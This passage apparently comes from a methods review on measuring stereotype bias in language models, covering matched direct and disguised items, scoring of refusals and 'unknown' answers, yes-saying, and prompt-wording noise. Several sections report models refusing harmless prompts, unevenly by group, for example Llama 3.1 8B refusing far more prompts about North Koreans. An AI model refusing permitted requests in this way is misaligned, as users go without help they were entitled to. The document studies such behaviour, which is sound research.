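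In a second study, with 48 students, Payne and colleagues ranked ten pairs of direct and indirect measures by how well they matched. Better-matched pairs tended to have higher correlations. In one indirect version, group names such as "Black Americans" replaced the photographs. Indirect ratings of these names correlated at 0.65 with direct ratings of the same names, at 0.48 with a scale of warm and cold feelings towards each group, and at 0.39 with direct ratings of photographs.

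Matching could also create false agreement if each person responds to a certain kind of task in the same way whatever its topic. Payne and colleagues checked this by adding photographs of beer and water. Direct and indirect ratings correlated at 0.44 for race and 0.41 for drinks, but no correlation between race and drinks ratings was reliably different from zero. The shared task alone therefore did not produce the agreement.

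Matched tests can still give different results. In a fourth study, the correlation was 0.71 among students encouraged to be honest, even if their views were not "politically correct", and 0.31 among those warned to watch for racial bias in themselves. Because the two tasks were otherwise so similar, the warning is the most likely reason for the difference. The same result would have been much harder to interpret with a questionnaire and a reaction-time test.

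These were small studies of American students, and the average correlation of 0.53 between matched tests leaves much of the variation unexplained. But other research supports their findings. Granados Samayoa and Fazio cite a study in which people's reports of their "gut reactions" correlated with their scores on indirect tests. Matching helps less with average scores than with correlations. Payne and colleagues warn against comparing averages, even between matched versions, because people give more neutral ratings to an unfamiliar character than to a face.

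### Replacing a label with a cue

*ImplicitBBQ* comes closer to a matched pair than most benchmarks. It keeps BBQ's questions but changes how the prompt indicates each person's group. Vedula and colleagues took candidate cues from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, and asked 110 people which group, if any, each cue suggested. They kept the 60 of 140 cues on which respondents largely agreed. These cover age, gender, region, religion, socio-economic status and caste. No cue for race passed, so the benchmark leaves race out.

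When a scene gives too little information to answer the question, the bias score is the share of answers that fit the stereotype minus the share that go against it, and "unknown" counts as neither. Vedula and colleagues tested eight open-weight models. The average score was 0.05 with labels and 0.31 with cues, and all eight models scored higher with cues. The models correctly answered "unknown" 87% of the time with labels but only 27% with cues. Together with the average score of 0.31, the 27% figure implies that about 52% of answers with cues fit the stereotype and about 21% went against it.

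Three closed models, which their developers offer only as a service, showed almost no bias on either version. On a smaller set of 600 items, their bias scores averaged about 0.07 both with labels and with cues. However, they guessed more often with cues. GPT-5-mini, for example, answered "unknown" 89% of the time with labels and 42% with cues, but its guesses leaned only slightly towards the stereotype. Counting only correct answers would not have distinguished this increase in guessing from an increase in bias.

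Besides hiding the label, the cue version adds a background line, replaces the grandfather with "Person B" and includes an instruction to use the "background characteristics" in the answer. To check whether the layout alone caused the guessing, Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen. The open-weight models then answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the layout alone did not cause it. But a model may still treat wrinkles and smooth skin as a hint because the prompt contains nothing else to base an answer on. A version with labels in the background line ("Person A is young. Person B is old.") would test this, but Vedula and colleagues did not include one.

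The option to decline also matters. The basic prompts printed in the paper ask for a one-word answer and do not list "unknown" as a choice. When Vedula and colleagues told the open-weight models to avoid stereotypes and to reply "Unknown" if the context was ambiguous, the average score on cues fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Adding five worked examples lowered it to 0.06. Some of the gap between labels and cues therefore seems to depend on whether a model is told that it may decline. But the same instruction also told models to avoid stereotypes, so the result doesn't show how much each part contributed.

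### Whether a cue means the same as a label

A cue can carry less information than the label it replaces. Wagh and Srivastava (2025), in *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, built a separate benchmark, also named ImplicitBBQ, by having GPT-4.1 rewrite BBQ items. In one item, "a man and a woman" became "Taylor and Morgan", and the model had to say who was the secretary. Both names are gender-neutral, so the model's guess can't be used to measure gender bias. Wagh and Srivastava acknowledge that such names may partly explain why GPT-4o's accuracy on gender fell by 4.2 percentage points. Across six categories, the change in accuracy ranged from a 7.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise for religion.

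They left age out because substitutes such as "someone who wears glasses" failed to convey it. But the people who checked cues for Vedula and colleagues accepted "needs reading glasses" as a sign of old age. Whether a cue works may depend on whom researchers ask and how they ask.

A cue can also convey more than group membership. One of Vedula and colleagues' cues for youth is "uses the latest smartphone", which in the taxi scene would be evidence about who can use a phone, regardless of age. They discarded scenes with a direct link to any of their cues, so they should have discarded the taxi scene too, though they may have printed it only to illustrate the prompts. Caste, which had the highest average score with cues (0.60), raises a similar problem. The only cue for Dalits, the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, is "is outcast", which states their exclusion outright. However,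 the cue can't explain all of the caste bias, because three of the open-weight models also scored between 0.39 and 0.48 with labels.

Even a cue that people interpret correctly may affect a model differently from the label. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for advice on health, pay or the law. They signalled the user's race or gender through a label, a first name, an earlier conversation or, for race, dialect. For each request, they measured how far the signal shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without the signal, then correlated these shifts across requests.

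For race, the shifts in answers from names and labels correlated at about 0.84, but those from dialect correlated at only about 0.49 with the shifts from other signals. Shifts from different signals of the same race correlated at 0.66 on average, while shifts from the same type of signal for Black and White users correlated at 0.98. How the prompt conveyed race therefore affected the answers more than which race it conveyed. This may be partly because adding any name or conversation changes the answer somewhat, whoever the user is. But the difference between groups also varied with the signal. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more positive answers than White users with some signals and less positive answers with others.

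These prompts concern the user's identity, whereas most bias items call for a judgement about someone else, so the exact figures may not apply to them. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) also studied users' identities in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, testing six kinds of cue on seven models. They found the cues highly correlated overall, but the choice of cue could still change the findings about bias. A score from a single cue is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats the group in general.

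### What a matched baseline can change

A matched baseline is a direct item that differs from its disguised version only in the disguise. In *Evaluating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, Wen, Bi and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of baseline can matter. They adapted biased statements from a Chinese dataset into 193 dialogues about age, gender, race and sexual orientation, translated them into English and ran each prompt ten times. The score is the percentage of answers that agree with the biased statement.

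Three of Wen and colleagues' conditions are relevant here. In the plain condition, the model sees only the statement and has to say whether it agrees. In the dialogue condition, several people discuss a situation and the last one voices the statement. The matched condition describes the same situation in ordinary sentences before giving the statement. Of these three, only the matched and dialogue conditions include a system instruction, which comes before the user's message. The averages for seven models, all now old, were as follows.

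| Model | Plain | Matched | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.8% | 22.9% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 5.0% | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 15.2% | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.3% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| GLM-3 | 9.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

The rank correlations that follow are this text's own calculations from these averages. The formula is

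ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks in two conditions and n is the number of models. For the plain and dialogue conditions, the squared differences add up to 46, so ρ = 1 − 276/336, or about 0.18. For the matched and dialogue conditions, they add up to 22, and ρ = 1 − 132/336, or about 0.61. A researcher who used the plain items would conclude that direct and disguised questions rank the models almost independently. With the matched items, the same dialogue scores suggest moderate agreement.

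The plain and matched conditions are both direct, and they correlate at 0.50. As in Payne and colleagues' first study, two direct measures correlate no more strongly than a direct and an indirect measure that use similar tasks.

The baseline also changes how large the effect of the disguise appears. Llama 3 agreed with 10.1% of the plain statements, 26.6% in the matched condition, and 27.5% in dialogues. Nearly all of the increase from plain statements to dialogues, which could be mistaken for hidden bias, therefore came from the added instruction and context. GLM-3's dialogue score is lower than its plain score but slightly higher than its matched one. Putting the statement into a dialogue added less than one percentage point to the matched score in five of the seven models, but it added 18.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 12.6 for GPT-4.

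Seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.61 would occur by chance about one time in twelve, and the difference between 0.18 and 0.61 could easily be due to chance. Removing GPT-4 changes the correlations from 0.18 and 0.61 to 0.37 and 0.94, so the difference remains, but its size depends heavily on that one model.

The matched baseline differs from the plain condition in both the instruction and the context, so comparing the two does not show which difference changed the scores. The matched and dialogue conditions share the instruction, so comparing them shows the effect of the disguise under that instruction, which may differ from its effect in ordinary use.

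### A checklist for matching

Each disguised version of the smartphone item can have an open partner that keeps most of its structure:

| Disguised version | Open partner |
|---|---|
| Taxi question with labels | The same scene, followed by "Judging by their ages, who is more likely to be uncomfortable using the phone?" and the same three answers |
| Word association | The same list, with the question "Does this word fit older or younger people better?" after each word |
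| Dialogue | The facts from the conversation in ordinary sentences, then the final remark as a statement to agree or disagree with |
| Cue | The same background line with "is young" and "is old" in place of the cues |
| Open writing task | The same opening, with a request to decide from the characters' ages which of them struggles |

The following steps help to keep other differences out of such a pair.

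1. Write the claim in one sentence before choosing a format. Both versions should concern the same group, trait and comparison, and both should be about people in general or both about individuals.
2. Offer the same answers in both versions, including the same way to decline. If the disguised task has no neutral answer, remove it from the direct one too.
3. Include the same facts in the same order, even those that only an earlier speaker or a background line supplies.
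4. Keep the instructions identical apart from the words that create the disguise. This applies to system instructions as well.
5. If a disguise requires two changes, write an extra version that makes only one of them.
6. Ask both people and the model under test which group each cue suggests. Drop any cue that is itself evidence for an answer, and use several cues for each group.
7. Add a control version with irrelevant details in place of the cues, to find out how often the model guesses anyway.
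8. Pair each question with its opposite, and swap the order in which the people appear.
9. Have someone other than the writer check every converted item, since errors are common even in careful work: Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, had people review 200 converted items, and 17 had critical faults.

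## Scoring answers, refusals and yes-saying

Scoring can create a gap between a direct and a disguised item even when the two are well matched. Language models often give answers that neither express nor reject a stereotype, such as a refusal, "unknown", the middle of a scale or a paragraph that needs interpreting. Researchers have to turn these answers into numbers, and direct and disguised items produce them at different rates.

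### Refusals

Suppose a model gets 100 direct items and 100 disguised ones on the same stereotypes, with these invented results:

| | Direct | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Biased answers | 12 | 27 |
| Unbiased answers | 28 | 63 |
| Refusals | 60 | 10 |
| Bias score, counting refusals as unbiased | 12% | 27% |
| Bias score, leaving refusals out | 30% | 30% |
| Lowest and highest possible score | 12–72% | 27–37% |

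Here the model refuses 60% of direct items and 10% of disguised ones, and 30% of its answers are biased in both formats. If refusals count as unbiased, disguise more than doubles the bias score, from 12% to 27%. If researchers leave refusals out, there is no gap. Both scores are legitimate. The first measures how often a user would see a biased answer, and the second measures how biased the answers are when the model gives one. Treating refusal as a separate outcome means reporting both the refusal rate and the share of answers that are biased for each format. Reported this way, the results show that the formats differ in how often the model answers but not in how biased its answers are.

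Leaving refusals out can skew the score because the refused items may differ from the rest. If the model refuses the 60 most offensive direct statements, its direct score covers only the 40 milder ones, while its disguised score covers nearly the full range. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, describes the same problem with graders that decline to give a verdict. Its remedy is to report worst-case bounds alongside the score. The last row of the table shows such bounds, calculated by counting every refusal first as unbiased and then as biased. The direct and disguised ranges overlap, so these results do not establish which format would show more bias if the model answered everything.

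Some researchers count refusals as good answers. *DeFrame* (2026) treats a refusal on BBQ as the "unknown" option, on the grounds that it shows an attempt to avoid bias. But a model can refuse prompts about one group more often than prompts about another. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Two of the models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans when asked how it would feel about, say, renting a room to the person. When asked what action to take, it refused 58 prompts about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

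Many audits delete refusals before scoring, which also removes this difference. Including them did not help. One automatic scorer counts words from a list of biased terms. On the questions about feelings, it scored answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as high, on average, as answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95 because a polite refusal contains no biased words, so the group that the model refused more often looked better treated. Of the seven scorers that Kashif and colleagues tried, only one showed a larger difference when they included refusals. It was another word list, and it reacted to refusals only because the list includes "can", which matched "I can't".

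Refusals are also easy to miscount. Llama wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe in 20 of its refusals, all to prompts about North Koreans. A search for the straight apostrophe would have missed these and cut the ratio of refusal rates on the action questions from 1.76 to 1.15. Sanctions on North Korea may explain some of the refusals, so the difference in refusal rates is not clear evidence of prejudice. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers, with a third category for answers that open with a disclaimer. A comparison of question formats needs the same figures for each format.

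### "Unknown" answers and midpoints

An "unknown" option gives a model a way to decline without refusing. BBQ's bias score for scenes with too little information has two factors:

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × S/(S + C) − 1)

where accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers, S is the number of guesses that fit the stereotype and C the number that go against it. The first factor measures how often the model guesses and the second how far its guesses lean.

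Models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that answers "unknown" 90 times in 100 and follows the stereotype in the other ten scores 0.1 × 1, or 0.10. A model that always guesses, 55 times with the stereotype and 45 times against it, scores 1 × 0.10, which is also 0.10. *B-score* (2025) removes the "unknown" option from BBQ to force a choice. The cautious model could then score as high as 1, if it also followed the stereotype in the other 90 answers, while the guessing model would still score 0.10. Many disguised tasks also force a choice, so if their scores differ from those on direct items that allow "unknown", the difference could come from bias, from the missing option to decline, or from both.

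Rating scales have no "unknown" option, and researchers disagree about what the middle answer means. Zhao and colleagues count only the two agreeing answers as biased, so "neutral" scores the same as "strongly disagree". *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) uses a six-point scale for its personality items so that answers can't cluster in the middle. It then converts the scores to a five-point scale to compare them with human data, which turns the two central answers into 2.6 and 3.4. No single answer converts to the neutral value of 3, so a model with no leaning has to give answers on both sides of 3 to appear neutral.

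### Free text and the models that code it

When a model answers in its own words, researchers usually have another model sort the answers into categories, using instructions that contain a scoring rule. For example, a grading prompt in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) has the grader first check whether an answer to a BBQ question expresses uncertainty and, if so, label it "no_bias". If the grader classifies a refusal as uncertainty, it will label the refusal unbiased, even if the researchers never decided that it should.

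Graders also differ from each other. Kashif and colleagues had four small models grade the same 63 refusals with the same instructions. One Gemma model flagged 86% of them as biased and a smaller one 98%, while Llama flagged 14% and Mistral 2%. The Gemma models also flagged most ordinary answers, so their high figures don't show that they were better at judging refusals.

Checking a grader against known answers helps if the check resembles the real task. Jin and colleagues chose GPT-4 to read the stories their models wrote because it answered 97% of BBQ questions correctly. But BBQ passages are a few sentences long, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may make more errors on longer texts. Which part of an answer is scored also matters, because a model's forced choice and its explanation can disagree, as Gan and colleagues found with BiAxisBias.

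### The same questions in three formats

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tests three small models on the same questions in three formats. The 360 questions are about gender and come from BBQ. Half are ambiguous, and half include enough information to answer. In the closed format, the model chose between the man, the woman and "unknown". In the rating format, it rated its agreement with a separate statement about each person, on scales of 2 to 10 points. In the open format, it answered freely, and a fourth model matched the answer to one of the original options. Each model answered every version ten times.

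For the ambiguous questions, the table gives the share of "unknown" answers and the bias scores in percentage points, where 100 would mean the model always followed the stereotype.

| Model | Closed | Rating | Open | "Unknown", closed | "Unknown", open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 63.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 50.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | −0.1 | 9.2 | 79.0% | 66.3% |

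Mistral is the most biased model in the closed format, by a small margin, and the least biased in the open format. Gemma goes from least to most biased, so the whole ranking reverses.

The BBQ formula helps to explain why, because dividing a score by the share of guesses gives the lean of those guesses. For Mistral, the lean is 16.4/36.5, or 0.45, in the closed format and 1.4/2.5, or 0.56, in free text. Its guesses leaned towards the stereotype about as much in both formats, but it rarely guessed in free text. The 0.56 is rough because it rests on only about 90 of 3,600 answers. Gemma guessed more often in free text than in the closed format, but its guesses leaned less towards the stereotype (0.27 against 0.51).

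Mistral was sometimes too cautious in free text. The grader coded 4,502 of its 7,200 open answers as "unknown". Only 3,600 were answers to ambiguous questions, so the grader must also have coded as "unknown" at least a quarter of the answers to questions whose text identified the person. The category combined real uncertainty, refusals and off-topic replies, and the grader sometimes used it too readily. Merzlyakova and colleagues therefore treat the low open scores as a drop in measured bias, which may not mean a drop in the underlying bias.

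The rating scores are close to zero for a different reason. Gemma's average was −0.1, yet 24.4% of its ratings were strongly stereotyped. Strong ratings in the opposite direction offset them, just as five ratings of 1 and five of 5 average 3, the same as ten ratings of 3. For Mistral, the share was 34.7%. Merzlyakova and colleagues conclude that the rating format can hide stereotyping, and they recommend reporting the share of extreme answers as well as the average.

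At least some of these ratings could have a more innocent explanation. Suppose a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths lesson, and nothing in the text shows who finds the subject hard. A sensible model might strongly disagree both that the girl is bad at maths and that the boy is. The scoring rule counts disagreement about the girl as −1, against the stereotype, and disagreement about the boy as +1, in favour of it. The average is zero, but half the ratings count as strongly stereotyped, even though the model treated the two children identically. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that a model may strongly disagree only to reject a statement that nobody could judge, and that their scores don't separate this from real disagreement.

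The order of the options also affected the scores. On closed questions with labels such as "man" and "woman", Mistral's score ranged from 7.4 to 30.7 depending only on that order.

Merzlyakova and colleagues repeated the comparison with 158 gender-related questions from American opinion surveys. These questions have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how far each model's answers were from the public's, on a scale where 0 means identical. In the closed format, Mistral was the closest of the three models (0.31) and Gemma the furthest (0.37), but on rating scales Gemma was the closest (0.16) and Mistral the furthest (0.23). All three models were closer to the public on rating scales, but this is partly because the researchers averaged the ratings before comparing them.

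As Merzlyakova and colleagues point out, changing the answer format also changes the task. In the closed format, a model that names the girl as bad at maths cannot also name the boy, but on a rating scale it can agree that both are. The scores may therefore differ because the model is making a different decision, rather than expressing the same judgement in another way. The study shows that the format can reverse a ranking, but it covers only one kind of bias in three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, so it does not show how often this happens in larger models.

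### Yes-saying and its opposite

A model that disagrees with both statements about the children might disagree with almost any statement. Psychologists have long worried about the opposite habit in people, yes-saying, and they check for it by using both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. In a test of anxiety, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Anxious people should agree with the first and disagree with the second, whereas yes-sayers agree with both.

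Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this check into a model of each answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The keying k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse ones, b is the response bias (a pull towards one end of the scale whatever the item says) and ε is noise. Averaged over many items, the noise drops out. The mean answer to forward items is then F = θ + b, and the mean answer to reverse items is R = 2m − θ + b. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait, which gives two estimates:

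trait = m + (F − R)/2

response bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model answers an anxiety questionnaire on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, and its mean is 4.0 on forward items and 3.6 on reverse items. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2, and its response bias is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model is therefore close to the midpoint in anxiety but strongly inclined to agree. The forward items alone would have given an anxiety score of 4.0, which is high, while the reverse items alone, flipped so that a high score means more anxiety, would have given a low score of 6 − 3.6 = 2.4.

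Meyer and colleagues gave 56 language models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Among people, mean answers to forward and reverse items correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82 on the five traits, as expected if people answer according to content. Among language models, the correlations ran from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with forward items also tended to agree more with reverse items. Under the response model, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from response bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation, which gives 81–90% for the language models and 9–16% for people.

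Some models favored the high end of the scale and others the low end, so "yes-saying" describes only part of the problem. Five models gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation. Among the open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, showed less bias than the open-weight models but more than the average person.

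The same habit can make a bad test look reliable. Across 29 personality and risk measures, scales with few or no reverse items had internal consistencies of 0.85 to 0.96 in the models, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On measures with equal numbers of forward and reverse items, consistency was about zero or below. Tasks were no safer than questionnaires, because a model choosing between two lotteries can favour option B whether or not it is the riskier one. Disguised tests that ask for a choice between two people therefore need to swap positions and labels, just as questionnaires need to balance forward and reverse items.

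Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk-taking, not prejudice, and their percentages may not apply to stereotype items. Developers train models to reject stereotypes but have little reason to train them on personality questions, such as whether they enjoy parties. Models' answers might therefore depend more on an item's content when the item is about a stereotype. Only a test with balanced stereotype items could show whether they do.

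Other evidence suggests that models may often tend to disagree. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models the same questions about legal texts in several wordings. The neutral wording offered two options, for instance that a sentence was or was not a definition. Other wordings asked whether the model agreed, or whether it disagreed, with the first option. Across the seven English tasks, all five models accepted the first option less often under both of these wordings than under the neutral one. GPT-4o, for instance, accepted it for 63% of the questions with the neutral wording, 42% when asked whether it agreed and 43% when asked whether it disagreed. This looks like a tendency to reject whatever claim the question contains. Braun concludes instead that models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. His counts fit that explanation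 less well, because a preference for "no" should have made the models accept the first option more often when asked whether they disagreed with it. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern.

### Why stereotypes alone are not enough

Many direct tests of bias contain only stereotypes, so every item is forward-keyed. The average answer is θ + b, and nothing in the data separates the two. Suppose one model has a prejudice level of 2 on a five-point scale and no response bias, while another has a prejudice level of 3 and a response bias of −1, towards disagreeing. Both average 2.0 on the stereotypes. Reverse-keyed items would tell them apart, because the first model would average 4.0 on them and the second 2.0.

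A habit of disagreeing lowers scores on agreement statements but has no obvious effect on a task where the model writes a name next to a word. A model with that habit would look less biased on the direct items than on the disguised ones, even if it suppressed nothing and its attitude were the same in both.

Prejudice researchers had the same problem in the 1950s with the F scale, a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes. Its scores correlated with measures of traits such as ethnocentrism and xenophobia, but *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes*, a 1956 report, warned that yes-saying might contribute more to these correlations than the content of the items. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* says such scales are vulnerable to yes-saying partly because all their items are scored in the same direction.

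Adding reverse-keyed items generally corrects for yes-saying. *True or False Keying Direction and Acquiescence* (2024) compared forward-only scales with reverse-only scales. The reverse scales predicted school achievement almost twice as well, but the two became more similar after a correction for yes-saying. For prejudice, though, good reverse items are hard to write. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a standard 22-item questionnaire, originally had six reverse items. One of those listed in UC San Diego's scoring guide is "Men are complete without women". Someone could disagree with that because they think everyone needs company, which has little to do with sexism.

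Glick, Fiske and colleagues (2000) gave the inventory to more than 15,000 people in 19 countries for *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy*. The six reverse-worded items translated badly and fitted poorly with the rest, so the researchers dropped them from the analysis and recommended wording every item in the sexist direction in future cross-cultural work. The 12-item short version tested in *Psychometric Properties of Short Versions of the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (Rollero, Glick and Tartaglia) has no reverse-worded items. Omitting them may do little harm with people, since Glick and colleagues found similar relations to other measures with and without reversed wording. It would be much riskier with models if response bias affects them as much on prejudice items as it does on personality items.

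Reversing a stereotype raises several problems. Adding "not" makes a sentence clumsy, and models handle negation unreliably, although Meyer and colleagues found the same response bias on reverse items without any negation. Stating the opposite can produce another stereotype. An unprejudiced model should reject both "women are worse managers than men" and "women are better managers than men", but if the two are scored as a keyed pair, rejecting both looks like a habit of disagreeing. A reverse item can also drift to a different subject. In the racism questionnaire reproduced in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), one forward item concerns whether Black people try hard enough, while a reverse-keyed item asks how much discrimination limits their chances, which a model can answer from what it learned about society in training. If the reverse items are compliments,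 a model that favors socially acceptable answers will reject the insults and accept the compliments. Keying can't detect this, because a real lack of prejudice would also move forward and reverse items in opposite directions.

Swapping the groups avoids much of this. A researcher can ask whether women are bad at managing people, ask the same about men, and subtract one rating from the other. If b is the same for both statements, it cancels, and a model that rejects everything scores zero. But a zero can hide a difference between the groups, because a model that gives every statement the lowest rating leaves no room for one to appear. b may also differ between the two statements if training has made a model more likely to reject insults to women than insults to men.

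Meyer and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, an easier method that keeps the items and reverses the answer scale for half of them, so that 5 sometimes means "strongly disagree". This would separate disagreement from a preference for high or low numbers. It would not help with a model that tends to reject any claim, since such a model would choose "disagree" wherever it appeared.

*JudgeSense* recommends reporting what a respondent that ignores the questions would score, which can be worked out before any model takes the test. For example, a script that always answers "strongly disagree" gets a perfect score on a benchmark made only of stereotypes.

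## Choosing models and prompts, and measuring the noise

A model's score on a direct test changes when researchers reword the question, and can change even when they ask the same question twice. A difference between a direct and a disguised format is therefore evidence about the formats only if it is larger than the differences between rewordings of a single format, measured on the same models.

### Who the respondents are

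A correlation between direct and disguised scores needs many respondents, and what it can mean depends on what counts as a respondent. Researchers can test many separate models, sample one model's answers many times, or have one model play many people. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that some studies treat a model as an individual and others treat it as a population.

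Across separate models, a positive correlation means that models that give more biased answers to direct items also tend to give more biased answers to disguised ones. The correlation does not show why the models differ. The cause could be prejudice, training or the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in personality scores.

Repeated runs of one model are useful for measuring noise, but they can't serve as separate respondents. They differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and setting it to zero removes most of it. If the direct and disguised items are in separate conversations, the seventh run of one has no connection with the seventh run of the other, so the expected correlation between the two sets of answers across runs is zero, however prejudiced the model is.

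Personas create variation by telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person. A correlation across personas shows whether the model portrays people who openly agree with stereotypes as also making biased choices. Such a correlation could appear even in a model that shows no bias when it answers without a persona. Sühr and colleagues found that without personas, answers to a personality test varied too little for factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Raising the temperature did not solve this. Personas produced enough variation, but none of the three models produced the five clear groups of items that the test produces in people.

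The best way to compare formats is therefore to treat each model as one respondent and repeated runs as extra measurements of that respondent. Contreras (2026) did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Each model answered 300 items 30 times, covering habits such as refusing harmless requests. Contreras weighted the runs so that each model counted once, which kept the sample size at 25 instead of 750. The models' rankings on direct items were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same habits, with an average correlation of −0.07. However, each habit had only five scenarios, so noise may have hidden some agreement.

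### Models from one family

Different models' answers are not always independent either. Developers release several sizes of one model, trained in similar ways, and other companies build new models from published ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions. In a set of 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

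Stances on political issues show a similar pattern. *IssueBench* (2025) reports that different sizes of one model family behave almost identically. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) shows that bias scores can be less uniform. On BBQ questions with too little information to answer, training to follow instructions lowered the bias score of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.6 to 1.4, on a scale from −100 to 100. Similar training raised the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 12.0 to 15.7.

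Suppose a study tests 12 models, four from each of three families, and the bias scores of models in the same family correlate at 0.8. For estimating an average, the number of independent models they are worth is

n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 12/(1 + 3 × 0.8) ≈ 3.5

where n is the number of models, k the number per family and ρ the correlation within a family. A similar calculation in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models voting on software packages were worth only about 1.6 independent ones.

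A similar problem affects correlations between formats. If the models within each family were identical, 12 models from three families would occupy only three points on a plot of direct against disguised scores. Three families would rank in the same order in both formats one time in six by chance. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing one model per family. If they test more, they can repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time, as Contreras did.

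### Rewording a direct question

Gan and colleagues built BiAxisBias to measure how much a bias score depends on the way of asking. It contains 200 stereotype statements, 20 in each of ten categories, such as age, religion, and gender combined with ethnicity. It puts them to models through 401 templates, which are prompts with a slot for the statement. One template is a neutral question about whether the model agrees. The others are 20 wordings of each of 20 variations:

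- five change the task, for instance to completing a sentence or choosing between two people
- five attribute the belief to someone else, such as the media
- five give the model a role, such as policy maker
- five change the tone, for instance to sceptical or indignant.

Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, produced 641,600 responses.

In a separate experiment, Gan and colleagues changed only the wording of the direct question. They wrote five versions, from "Do you agree with this statement?" to "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?" The models answered yes or no at temperature zero. For 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer differed across the five wordings.

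Some of those answers might have changed without any rewording. To check, Gan and colleagues took 320 of the combinations and compared the answers to three different wordings with the answers from three identical calls. The answer changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings, averaged over every possible set of three, and in 6.3% with identical calls. Noise could therefore account for more than half of the changes that seemed to come from rewording.

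Whether the remaining difference is reliable depends on what counts as a respondent. If the 320 combinations are independent, the difference is 4.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 7.47. If the eight models are the respondents, the interval is −0.53 to 8.97, which includes zero. In at least one model, repeating an identical call changed more answers than rewording did.

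Rewording changed each model's overall score by 5 to 14 points but had little effect on the ranking of the eight models. Compared with the ranking based on all five wordings, four of the wordings each put at most one of the 28 pairs of models in a different order, and the fifth put four pairs in a different order.

### The same statements in four tasks

Changing the task affected the ranking more. Gan and colleagues turned the 200 statements into four kinds of task modelled on existing benchmarks. In one, the model completed a sentence or chose between two people. In the other three, it answered a question about a scene, picked the more coherent continuation of a text, or picked the more natural of two sentences. Nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once across the four tasks. For example, GPT-5.4 was 6.75 points less biased than Llama 3 70B on questions about a scene but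 24 points more biased when picking the more natural sentence.

Some of the nine reversals involved near ties, but the confidence intervals supported a real change of order in five. The two least similar tasks differed on roughly eight pairs, twice as many as the least typical wording did. This suggests that changing the task has an effect beyond that of rewording, although the wording experiment used a different kind of question from any of the four tasks.

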